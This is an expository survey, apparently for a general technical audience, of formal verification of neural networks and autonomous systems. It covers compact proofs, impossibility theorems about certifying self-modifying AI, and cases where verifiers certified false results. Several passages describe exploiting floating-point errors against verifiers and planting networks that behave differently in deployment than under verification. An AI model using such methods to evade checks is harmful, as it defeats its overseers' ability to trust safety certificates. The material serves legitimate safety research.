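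A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the four leftovers, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so together they could lengthen a vector about 30 times. Taking the difference between two scores adds a factor of √2, which brings the maximum to 43. To reach it, each matrix would have to turn the vector it lengthens most to exactly the direction that the next matrix lengthens most. This is very unlikely, because the leftovers look like random noise. But a sound proof has to rule it out, and the researchers know no way to do so for all four matrices without multiplying them.

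For this network, replacing a method that gives a bound below 8 with the one that gives 97 lowers the certified accuracy from 64% to 29%. In the last row of the accuracy table, the program bounds the error in the direct effect by singular values alone, and the proof certifies the equivalent of only 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

These losses occur within one layer. If each layer loosened a bound by a factor of five, ten layers would loosen it by a factor of about 10 million. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

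### Finite inputs and average accuracy

These networks have finitely many possible inputs, so the trade-off between computation and tightness doesn't depend on uncountability. Brute force still becomes impractical as the inputs get longer. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certified 88.4% accuracy for these networks in under two minutes.

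Brute force is sometimes possible in principle even for uncountable input sets. A program that calculates a function of a real number to a fixed precision reads only finitely many digits of the input, so one run covers every number that starts with those digits. If the input set is compact, finitely many runs cover all of it. Gross and colleagues mention this method but don't use it.

The theorem is also weaker than the reach-avoid property because, like a test result, it concerns only average accuracy, with all sequences equally likely. A bound of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers. The computation establishes more than the theorem states, because it identifies groups of sequences on which the network is always right. The same work can therefore bound the accuracy for any other distribution over the 16.8 million sequences, but it still wouldn't cover a sequence that contains the number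 64. In CoinRun, the corresponding theorem would bound the agent's average success over levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which the original agent could satisfy.

### Group operations and modular addition

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to networks with ReLU neurons. Each network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and has to output the result of performing one after the other. The explanation describes an idealised network with so much symmetry that a single run determines the margin by which the right answer outscores the others for all 14,400 pairs. A program then bounds the difference between the real and idealised networks. If the difference is smaller than the margin, the real network's answer is right too.

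This took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but close to 0% for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of those networks didn't fit their explanation. An earlier explanation from another team produced a bound of 0% for every network. But a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because translating the explanation into a proof may weaken the bound.

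*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers and subtract 59 if the sum is 59 or more, so that 58 + 3 = 2. The main network has 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron roughly computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates an integral whose exact value identifies the right answer. From the weights alone, the researchers proved that the error in this approximation is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the group of neurons. The true error is 3% to 5%. Their proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that errors in neighbouring rectangles don't cancel. It covers only this step of the network's calculation, so it doesn't bound the network's accuracy.

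The modular-addition network has about 200,000 parameters, and none of the networks in these three works has more than one layer of neurons. The 2025 verification competition included far larger networks, but most of the questions about them concerned tiny changes to one input. Compact proofs cover all inputs, but Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether such proofs can scale to larger models.

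So far, the clearest use of compact proofs has been to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) judges four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science and finds compact proofs promising. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs. Even if compact proofs test explanations well, they may not be a practical way to certify safety.

### Estimates instead of proofs

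Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might deal with compounding errors by estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, develops such heuristic estimates by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

The four leftover matrices show how much this can help. Let the size of a matrix be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sizes of the four leftovers multiply to 1,932, which is a sound upper bound on the size of their product. The matrices meet in 32 dimensions at each of the three multiplications. If they are unrelated, the expected size is about

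1,932 / √(32³) ≈ 11.

The true size is about 12. The sound bound is 160 times too high. The estimate is off by only about a tenth, but it is below the true size, so it isn't a sound upper bound.

In May 2026, the Center published results for whole networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights over normally distributed inputs. The method calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, whereas sampling runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results.

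The average output of one neuron can be calculated exactly. If z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of relu(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 draws to reach a standard error of 0.001. After the first layer, the values no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method tracks their means, their covariances and, if there is enough compute, further numbers called cumulants that describe departures from the normal shape. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order.

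Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. It becomes less accurate as networks get deeper.

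The advantage grows for rare events. Testing needs millions of trials to bound a one-in-a-million failure rate, whereas an analytic estimate doesn't depend on observing a failure. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could make catastrophic failures much rarer by training networks to minimise such estimates. They have demonstrated this kind of training only by making one network imitate another that has random weights.

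Their theorem bounds the squared error on average over random networks, so large errors are uncommon among such networks, but it guarantees nothing about a particular one. Sampling is more reliable here because, when testers draw inputs at random, the confidence level of their bound on the failure rate holds for any fixed network, however its weights were set.

This matters because training makes weights depend on one another. The network that finds the largest number works only because of how its weights combine, and an estimate that treated them as unrelated would leave out that mechanism. It could also leave out a mechanism that causes a rare failure. An estimate could put a household robot's chance of falling down the stairs at 0.01% when the true figure is 1%, and a proof checker would not detect the error. It is safer to use the estimates to choose which policy or certificate a verifier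 should check next, since an error there only wastes computing time.

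## Theorems on what cannot be verified

Gross and colleagues measured how much computation their own proofs needed, so a better method might need less. An impossibility theorem covers every method of a certain kind, including those nobody has invented yet. Such a theorem may concern all programs, all ways of dividing up a state space, or all goals an agent could receive, whereas a developer usually wants to verify one system against one specification. Whether these theorems show that nobody will ever be able to verify advanced AI, as some researchers conclude, therefore depends on what they quantify over.

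### No verifier can decide every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

A similar argument applies to the household robot. Suppose a verifier could decide, for every control program, whether the robot ever drives down the stairs. For any program M, we can write a controller that keeps the robot parked while running M and sends it down the stairs if M halts. This controller is safe exactly when M runs forever, so the verifier would also decide whether M halts. By Turing's theorem, no algorithm can do that for every M.

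The result has the form

for every verifier, there is a program that it fails to decide.

No single program defeats every verifier, because for any given controller, either a verifier that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is correct. That doesn't help a developer, who also needs a proof. Some individual programs can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms, even if they are safe. A contrived example is a controller that searches through all proofs from the axioms and drives the robot down the stairs if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the robot never moves, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms can't prove that it never moves. Someone who accepts the consistency of the axioms as a further axiom can prove it in one line.

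Developers can choose a design because it is easy to verify. In the first corridor, every controller that multiplies the distance to the charger by a fixed factor between 0 and 0.8 docks safely, and the same few lines of algebra prove this for all of them. A verifier that accepts these controllers and returns "don't know" for every other program is sound. Rice's theorem rules out only a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. Because a sound verifier may be incomplete, developers may have to give up a safe system that they can't prove is safe.

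### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

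Requiring a controller to halt doesn't by itself make its safety decidable. Consider a controller that receives a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and drives down the stairs if M has halted by then. It always finishes, but it is safe for every n only if M never halts. Deciding safety for such controllers is therefore as hard as the halting problem. If the inputs are finite in number, a verifier can run the controller on each one, although Dijkstra's multiplier shows how long that can take.

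Building from proven operations is the more useful half of the proposal, but it works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined. If every operation leaves the robot inside the corridor, so does any sequence of them. But a five-degree turn may be harmless, and eighteen of them can still point the robot at the stairs.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system. But he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot proved this by showing how to write, for any Turing machine M, a statement describing a halting run of M, which some finite structure satisfies exactly when M halts. So no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety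 property holds on all possible finite hardware.

This is correct, but a household robot has one computer with a known amount of memory. The reply matters if the hardware can grow without limit, or if the system can rewrite itself into forms nobody specified in advance. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI system would rewrite itself in this way.

### Systems that switch between modes

Undecidability also affects the models of physical systems that verifiers use. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with switches between modes, such as driving and charging. *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) studies models in which each variable changes at a rate between two constants, which may differ from mode to mode. It proves that an algorithm can decide whether such a system ever reaches an unsafe state, provided that every switch that changes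 a variable's permitted rates also resets that variable.

Without the reset rule, the problem is undecidable, even if every variable is a simple clock except for one stopwatch, which can pause. Proofs of this kind use the variables as memory. A clock with the exact value 1/2ⁿ can store the number n, however large, so a few variables can simulate any computer program.

The household robot's battery breaks the reset rule because its charge falls while driving and rises while charging, but never jumps to a preset value. Some properties of the robot can still be proved, even if the general problem is undecidable. For example, if the robot always heads for the charger at 20% and the trip never uses more than 5%, the battery never runs out on the way.

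### What is decidable over the real numbers

An uncountable state space doesn't by itself make a problem undecidable. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, with any combination of "for every" and "there exists". The algorithm works by eliminating variables. For example, the statement

there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0

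is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. After enough eliminations, only arithmetic with known numbers remains. The dL proofs about aircraft relied on such an algorithm, which is practical only for a few variables.

No algorithm can decide every statement of whole-number arithmetic, although the whole numbers are countable. Whole numbers can encode programs, but polynomial arithmetic over the reals can't distinguish them from the other reals. Adding the sine function, which appears in models of robots that turn, makes this possible because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number. No general method can therefore decide statements with sines over all real numbers.

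Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, showed that a small tolerance for error makes many of these problems decidable. Suppose m is the robot's smallest clearance from a wall over a bounded set of starting positions, and it crashes if m is zero or less. A computer can calculate m to any desired precision, but if m is exactly zero, no number of digits will prove it. So the verifier picks a tolerance δ, say one centimetre, and calculates an estimate within δ/2 of m:

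- If the estimate is above δ/2, then m is positive, and the verifier answers "safe".
- Otherwise, m is at most δ, and the verifier answers "unsafe under a perturbation of size δ".

The answer "safe" is always correct for the original system. The other answer may be a false alarm, but only when the robot comes within a centimetre of the wall, which an engineer would probably want to know. If the true clearance is between zero and one centimetre, the verifier may give either answer. If it is larger, the verifier always answers "safe". The method is therefore sound, and it is complete for systems that are safe by more than δ.

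Gao and colleagues prove this for all computable functions, including sines, exponentials and many solutions of differential equations, as long as every variable has a bounded range. For questions of the form "is there an unsafe state?", with functions computable in polynomial time, the problem is NP-complete, like exact verification of ReLU networks. Further alternations between "for every" and "there exists" make it harder. If the functions include solutions of well-behaved differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

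A single bounded statement can describe a run of fixed length but not an endless one. A certificate avoids this limit because "V falls at every state in this box" is a single bounded statement that, if true for a suitable V, proves a property of runs of any length.

### A minimum number of cells

A decidable problem can still be too large to solve in practice. With 100 cells per axis, a grid has 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. Cells of other shapes and sizes might scale better than a grid, but *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) proves a limit on scalability for every division into finitely many cells.

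The systems have n real variables and evolve by x′ = f(x), without noise or control inputs. Each starting point produces one true run of l states. The finite model records only the starting cell, so it allows a set of runs that includes the true one. The model's error for a starting point is the squared distance between the true run and the allowed run furthest from it, divided by l. The distortion D is the average of this error over random starting points, and √D is roughly the typical worst deviation per step.

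The term comes from the theory of lossy compression. A finite model compresses each run into the name of a cell, much as an image format compresses a photograph into a smaller file, and in both cases a shorter description means a less accurate reconstruction. If N is the number of cells, a simplified form of the main theorem is

N ≥ (K/D)^(n/2), where

K = [n e^(2h/n) / (2e Γ(1 + n/2)^(2/n)) + e^(2h∞/n)] / (l c^(2/n)).

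Here h is the entropy of the runs, which measures how widely they spread out, and h∞ is a stricter version that depends on where they are packed most densely. The constant c limits how much of the set of runs fits into a ball of a given radius, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent matters most, because halving the typical deviation √D multiplies the minimum number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 4 in two dimensions and 64 in six.

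The proof encloses each set of allowed runs in the smallest possible ball. Some allowed run is always so far from the true one that its squared distance is at least

(distance from the true run to the ball's centre)² + (radius of the ball)².

Compression theory limits how small the first term can be on average with only N centres. The second term can't be small for every cell, because N small balls can't cover all the runs. These two limits become the two terms in K.

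The simplest example is a system in which nothing moves, inside a cube with sides of length 1. Applying the formula to it shows how much a better division could save while matching the accuracy of a grid with 100 cells per axis:

| Dimensions | Cells in the grid | Lower bound for any division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 3,700 |
| 4 | 100 million | 8.6 million |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 19 billion |

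In six dimensions, then, even perfectly chosen cells could save at most a factor of about 53.

The dynamics matter too. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer analyse the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Every step doubles small differences. For suitable values of N, they calculate the best achievable distortion exactly:

D = 7(4^l − 1) / (36 l N²).

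For a typical deviation of 0.01, runs of five steps need about 630 cells and runs of ten steps about 14,300, although the state is a single number. With an approximation suited to fine divisions, the general lower bound on D is about half the true optimum, so it is nearly tight for this system.

They also tried a three-dimensional non-linear system, with uniform grids of up to a million cells. The distortion D was generally about 100 times the lower bound. Since the number of cells N grows as D^(−3/2) in three dimensions, a division that reached the bound could match the grids' distortion with about a thousandth of the cells. But nobody knows whether such a division exists, because the bound may be loose here.

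### Methods that avoid the limit

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer note that the theorem extends to overlapping cells and to any finite collection of sets that together contain all the runs, so changing the shape of the cells doesn't avoid it. The theorem doesn't cover the noisy corridor or systems in which a controller still has to choose its actions, and they leave control inputs to future work.

More importantly, D measures how accurately the finite model reproduces runs, and a proof may not need much accuracy. In the first corridor, 76 equal cells were enough to prove that the robot docks within 76 steps. If the cells instead shrink towards the charger, with boundaries at 10 metres, 8 metres, 6.4 metres and so on, each 0.8 times the last, then every step moves the robot exactly one cell inwards. With these cells, 14 are enough to prove that it docks within 14 steps, which is the true figure.

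Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer use the same construction for stable systems in any number of dimensions. Suppose a function V of the state is positive everywhere except at the target and shrinks to at most 0.8 times its value at every step. The cells are then nested shells between successive values of V. About 21 shells prove that V falls to a hundredth of its starting value, whether the system has two variables or two hundred. The model locates the system poorly, since opposite sides of a room can belong to the same shell, but it is accurate enough to prove that the system arrives.

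This proof relies mainly on the function V, and the shells are hardly necessary once V is known. The theorem doesn't limit certificates or symbolic proofs like those of Teuber and colleagues, because they don't list a finite collection of sets that cover the runs. For a stable linear system in six dimensions, a quadratic certificate has only 21 coefficients, and standard matrix calculations can find and check it. For neural certificates, however, the checks by Žikelić, Badings and their colleagues need a number of cells that grows exponentially with the dimension. This growth comes from their checking method, and the theorem doesn't show whether another method could avoid it.

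### Agents that must meet every goal

Other impossibility claims are about general agents, and their conclusions depend heavily on definitions. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that accept goals with ordered steps, such as "fetch the key, then open the door". An agent has a uniform failure rate δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. They prove that when goals can have any number of steps, only an optimal agent can have a uniform failure rate below 100%.

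The proof repeats a task. Suppose the household robot's probability of docking is 99.9% of the best possible. Ask it to dock, return to its starting point and dock again, 693 times in total. Its relative probability of success is then at most

0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.4999,

which is below a half, and more repetitions push it as close to zero as desired.

This argument assumes that the robot handles each repetition just as it handles the task alone. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and a deterministic policy without memory. Such a policy fails some goals for the simpler reason that it always takes the same action in the same state. For example, it cannot make the robot turn left at a certain door the first time and right the second time.

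The result gives developers a reason to state a limit on the length of the task. With at most 100 repetitions, the same robot's relative chance of success is still about 90%. Repetition does not reduce the chance of success for a robot that docks with certainty, like the one in the first corridor.

Lu and colleagues respond to their own theorem by certifying agents on one transition at a time, for example whether a robot that steps on a wet tile slips. They offer the agent a choice between two bets: that exactly r slips will occur in n attempts, or exactly r + 1. The value of r at which the agent switches bets reveals what probability it acts on. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, the estimate differs from the true probability p by at most

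1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

With 100 attempts, δ = 1% and p = 50%, that is about 0.8 percentage points. In a simulated maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. When the objects lay on transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. But the auditor needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, before certifying anything. The method can therefore test whether an agent understands a known environment, but not whether it understands an unknown one.

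### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

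The basic proof takes a system A that judges whether programs halt, and constructs a program G that first runs A on G itself. If A answers that G halts, G runs forever. Otherwise, G halts at once. A safe system can't answer that G halts, because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. So A gives some other answer, and G halts. People who trust A to be safe can use this argument to prove that G halts, but A can't give that answer, so by the definition A is not an AGI. A more elaborate version covers systems that use randomness or may never finish. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove similar results for planning and for finding paths in graphs.

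This result is more concrete than Rice's theorem because it gives a specific problem that each system can't solve. But the problem is about the system's own answers, and a different trusted system could solve it. People have the same limitation. If a program runs forever when a particular mathematician certifies that it halts, and halts otherwise, colleagues who trust her never to be wrong can prove that it halts. She can't certify this herself, so by this definition she also falls short of human ability.

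Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans can outreason every machine. They acknowledge a standard objection to older arguments for that claim, that humans can't be certain of their own soundness either. They also write that looser definitions of safety and trust may be enough in practice, but they obtain a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of firm answers.

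The theorem is not an obstacle to the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's proposal. A proof checker should be safe and trusted, but it does not need to be an AGI. It can reject proofs about programs like G without affecting any robot anyone would want to build.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita makes the broadest claim, that no general AI system can have a lasting, algorithmic certificate of safety. He represents self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. His central theorem assumes that the result of an update depends only on what the current program computes, not on its particular code. It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and remains so after the update, and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. It then follows directly from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether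 the update leaves its safety status unchanged.

From this he infers that, even for a program already known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be safe. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. His own example shows that the inference is invalid. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update deletes every output except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the first update, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that its successor will be unsafe. The undecidable cases are programs whose present safety is unknown.

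A system can also keep its certificate while it continues to change. Suppose the corridor robot starts with a steering factor of 0.8 and keeps replacing it with a slightly smaller positive one, forever. Each update changes its behaviour, but the algebra for factors between 0 and 0.8 covers every version in advance. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if developers restrict the permitted updates, but he counts that as giving up generality. His conclusion therefore depends on defining a general system as one that can rewrite itself without restriction.

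He also argues that supervision by other AI systems can't help, because any adequate supervisor would itself have to be a general, self-modifying system and would also need a supervisor. A weaker supervisor, in his account, sees only finitely many of the system's behaviours, and he proves that some unsafe system will behave correctly on exactly those. This result formalizes the weakness of testing, and it applies to verifiers that only observe outputs. A proof checker, which can be small and never change, instead examines an argument about the program's code, and that argument can cover infinitely many inputs.

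A self-modifying system could therefore be designed to run a new version only after a fixed checker accepts a proof that the version is safe. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is also safe, relative to the same model and specification. The system would have to forgo improvements whose safety it couldn't prove. Gumbau Mezquita is right that this restriction has a drawback, but neither Rice's theorem nor his extension of it implies that the remaining improvements would be too few to be useful.

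## Verified results that were false

A self-modifying system that waits for a proof before each update is only as safe as the program that checks the proof. Verifiers that implement sound methods have reported false results because they stopped a calculation too early, rounded a number the wrong way or contained an ordinary bug.

### A calculation that stopped too early

The grid calculation for the noisy corridor had a deadline of ten steps, so the verifier finished after ten rounds of value iteration. Without a deadline, value iteration approaches the true probability but may never reach it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop.

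Suppose the household robot is stuck in a doorway at the top of the stairs. At every step it stays stuck with probability 0.998, falls with probability 0.001, and gets free and docks with probability 0.001. Falling and docking are equally likely, so the robot eventually falls with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts from x₀ = 0 and calculates

x_{k+1} = 0.001 + 0.998 x_k,

where x_k is the probability of falling within k steps. The first two values are 0.001 and 0.001998. A common rule was to stop once the value changes by less than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the program stops at the second value, because the last change was 0.000998. It reports a failure probability of about 0.2%, when the true figure is 50%.

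Early in the calculation, the value changes slowly because the robot usually stays where it is. In this model, the remaining error is always 499 times the last change. A threshold of one in a million would give a good answer here, but no threshold works for every model. If the probabilities of falling and docking were each one in ten million, the program with that threshold would stop after its first step and report one in ten million.

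Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege showed in 2014 that such stopping rules can produce arbitrarily wrong results, according to *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025). *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that all model-checking programs used a best-effort rule without any guarantee until researchers found a sound one.

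### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's solution, interval iteration, runs a second calculation from above. It starts from y₀ = 1 and uses the same update, so the next values are 0.999 and 0.998002. The true probability always lies between x_k and y_k, and the gap between them is

y_k − x_k = 0.998ᵏ.

The program stops only when the gap between its lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure is small enough. For a gap of 0.001, it needs about 3,450 steps and then reports a probability between 0.4995 and 0.5005. After two steps, it could have reported only that the probability was between 0.002 and 0.998. The upper bound counts every run in which the robot is still stuck as a failure, so it can't be lower than the true probability.

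Christel Baier and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to expected rewards, such as the average energy the robot uses before it docks. Unlike a probability, which can't exceed 1, an expected reward has no natural limit, so the program must first calculate a safe upper bound to start from.

The upper bound can also get stuck. If the robot drives back and forth between two rooms forever, it never falls, so the true probability is 0. But each room's upper bound is a copy of the other's, and both stay at 1. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives a similar example and traces the problem to this circular dependence. Interval iteration never finishes in this case, so it certifies nothing. The remedy is to find groups of states that the system can stay in forever and merge each into one state before starting.

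Even these sound algorithms can be published or implemented with errors. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) describes an alternative called sound value iteration, which derives its upper bounds differently and performs better overall. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission that matters in only one of 78 standard benchmark models. They also mention an established model checker whose implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs.

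### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a correct algorithm give a wrong answer. A computer's standard double-precision numbers hold 53 significant binary digits, one too few for 2⁵³ + 1. With downward rounding, the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right, and as 1 if it subtracts first.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point errors against two network verifiers, one complete and one incomplete. For the complete verifier, they searched efficiently for inputs that violated the robustness it had certified for an already trained network. For the incomplete one, they constructed a network that made it give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solver that a verifier relied on. In all these cases, a verifier that accounted for its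 own rounding errors could have avoided the mistake.

*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that a property proved for a network can fail to hold once the network is deployed. Verifiers prove properties of a network defined with real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The paper presents networks that detect the precision or order of the calculation and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested failed to bound what these networks did in deployment.

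The verifier's proof can already be correct for the real-number network, so repeating it in exact arithmetic wouldn't help unless the deployed network also used exact arithmetic. Interval arithmetic that follows one order of additions gives a range containing the exact sum, but a computer that adds in another order may get a result outside that range. To cover every order, the verifier would have to find which orders give the lowest and highest results, and the researchers argue that this makes verification much harder.

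Someone has to plant a hidden switch of this kind. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, so it matters mainly for inputs close to a decision boundary. A verifier could require the property to hold by a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but this requires a sound bound on that error. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, makes such bounds easier to get.

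### Planted counterexamples

Ordinary bugs in verifiers are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answers to difficult verification problems. The yearly competition among verifiers relies largely on them checking one another. If one reports that a property holds and no other finds a counterexample, the claim is accepted. In 2023, a verifier reported proving every property in a set of transformer problems, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

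In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers. For each one, they chose a random point near the edge of the permitted region around an input, then trained a network to give that point the wrong label while resisting attacks elsewhere in the region. They kept the point only if strong attack programs couldn't find a counterexample. This produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs with the right label, although the permitted changes were as large as 0.2 or 0.5.

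Three of the four verifiers tested reported proofs of some of these false properties. Two of the three used the same software library, which incorrectly treated the window for averaging neighbouring values as always moving by its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of the third verifier reported proofs of 19 of the 20 false properties of transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

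As the shared library shows, two verifiers can agree because they contain the same mistake, so comparing them with one another can miss errors. A clean record on the benchmark is also limited evidence. The fourth verifier made no false claims, but it also found none of the hidden counterexamples, so a program that always answered "don't know" would have done equally well.

Kaulen and colleagues included a set of these problems in the 2025 competition. A team loses 150 points for a false answer and earns 10 for a correct one, but the penalty applies only if somebody can show that the answer is false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the rules for showing this were also flawed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. If a property held for every input up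 to 1 but failed at 1.00001, one verifier could correctly prove it while another received credit for refuting it.

Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment to check whether the output violates the property. That run also uses rounded arithmetic, so rounding can still affect the verdict in borderline cases. If the output violates the property only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the team gets its points, but the result doesn't count against teams that reported a proof.

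### Rounding outwards and calculating exactly

Interval iteration has a simple defence against rounding errors. Modern processors let a program choose the direction of rounding, so it can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal places, for example, it would store one third as 0.333 in a lower bound and 0.334 in an upper bound. The true probability then stays between the bounds, however many steps the program takes, but the bounds may approach each other more slowly or never get close enough.

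A program can also avoid rounding by calculating with fractions, but these can become very long. In the doorway example, the exact value of x after 3,450 steps is a fraction whose denominator has more than 9,000 digits. Exact programs therefore often solve the equations directly. Here the equation is x = 0.001 + 0.998x, and the solution is ½.

### Checking the result

A verifier can produce a certificate that a simpler program checks, so the whole verifier doesn't have to be trustworthy. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues developed such certificates for finite Markov decision processes in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025). For an upper bound, the certificate assigns a number to each state, and the checker confirms that a step of value iteration wouldn't increase any of these numbers. This is the finite counterpart of a supermartingale certificate,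 whose value never rises on average.

In the doorway example, the check takes one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a program claims that the probability of falling is at most 0.6. The checker calculates

0.001 + 0.998 × 0.6 = 0.5998,

which is no more than 0.6, so it accepts the claim. For the false result of 0.002, it gets 0.002996. This is higher than the claimed bound, so the checker rejects it, without having to know how the program arrived at 0.002 or why it stopped.

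Lower bounds need another condition. In the example with two rooms, someone could falsely claim that the robot falls with probability 1 from either room. One step of value iteration leaves both values at 1, so a check of the values alone would accept the claim. The certificate must therefore also assign each state with a positive lower bound a finite distance to the stairs, greater than that of some possible next state. Each room's distance would then have to be greater than the other's, which is impossible, so the check rejects the claim.

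Rounding often makes the values violate the required conditions slightly, which invalidates the certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues had the most success with interval iteration when they rounded outwards and set each new value to 95% of the calculated value plus 5% of the old one. This slows the calculation but keeps the values moving in one direction, so rounding errors are less likely to invalidate the certificate.

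The researchers tested the method on 447 problems, allowing up to 15 minutes for each. Either an exact algorithm or this version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of them. Checking the certificates also helped them find bugs in their own program. Certificates usually took less than a minute to produce for models with up to 100,000 states, but the program generally ran out of time above 10 million states.

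### Proving the checker correct

A checker can also contain bugs, so Chatterjee and colleagues proved theirs correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write the definitions and main steps of a proof, and the proof assistant fills in the details. A small kernel checks every inference, so a bug in the rest of the program can't make it accept a false theorem. The researchers then generated the checker's code from the verified definitions. The checker uses exact fractions and usually takes less than 30 seconds for a model with a million states.

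Kohlen and colleagues instead used Isabelle/HOL to verify interval iteration itself. They first proved that the algorithm gives correct bounds when it calculates with real numbers. They then replaced the real numbers with numbers rounded down for lower bounds and up for upper bounds. The proof extends to code in LLVM, a low-level language that a compiler turns into processor instructions. On all 49 test problems, which had between 1 million and 100 million states, the program's bounds came within one in a million of each other.

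The cost of these guarantees was moderate:

| Method | Cost compared with the unverified version |
|---|---|
| Exact algorithm that produces a certificate | usually up to 2 times the running time |
| Interval iteration that produces a certificate | usually 1.5 to 4 times the running time |
| Verified interval iteration | similar running time, about 20% more memory than a version with ordinary rounding |

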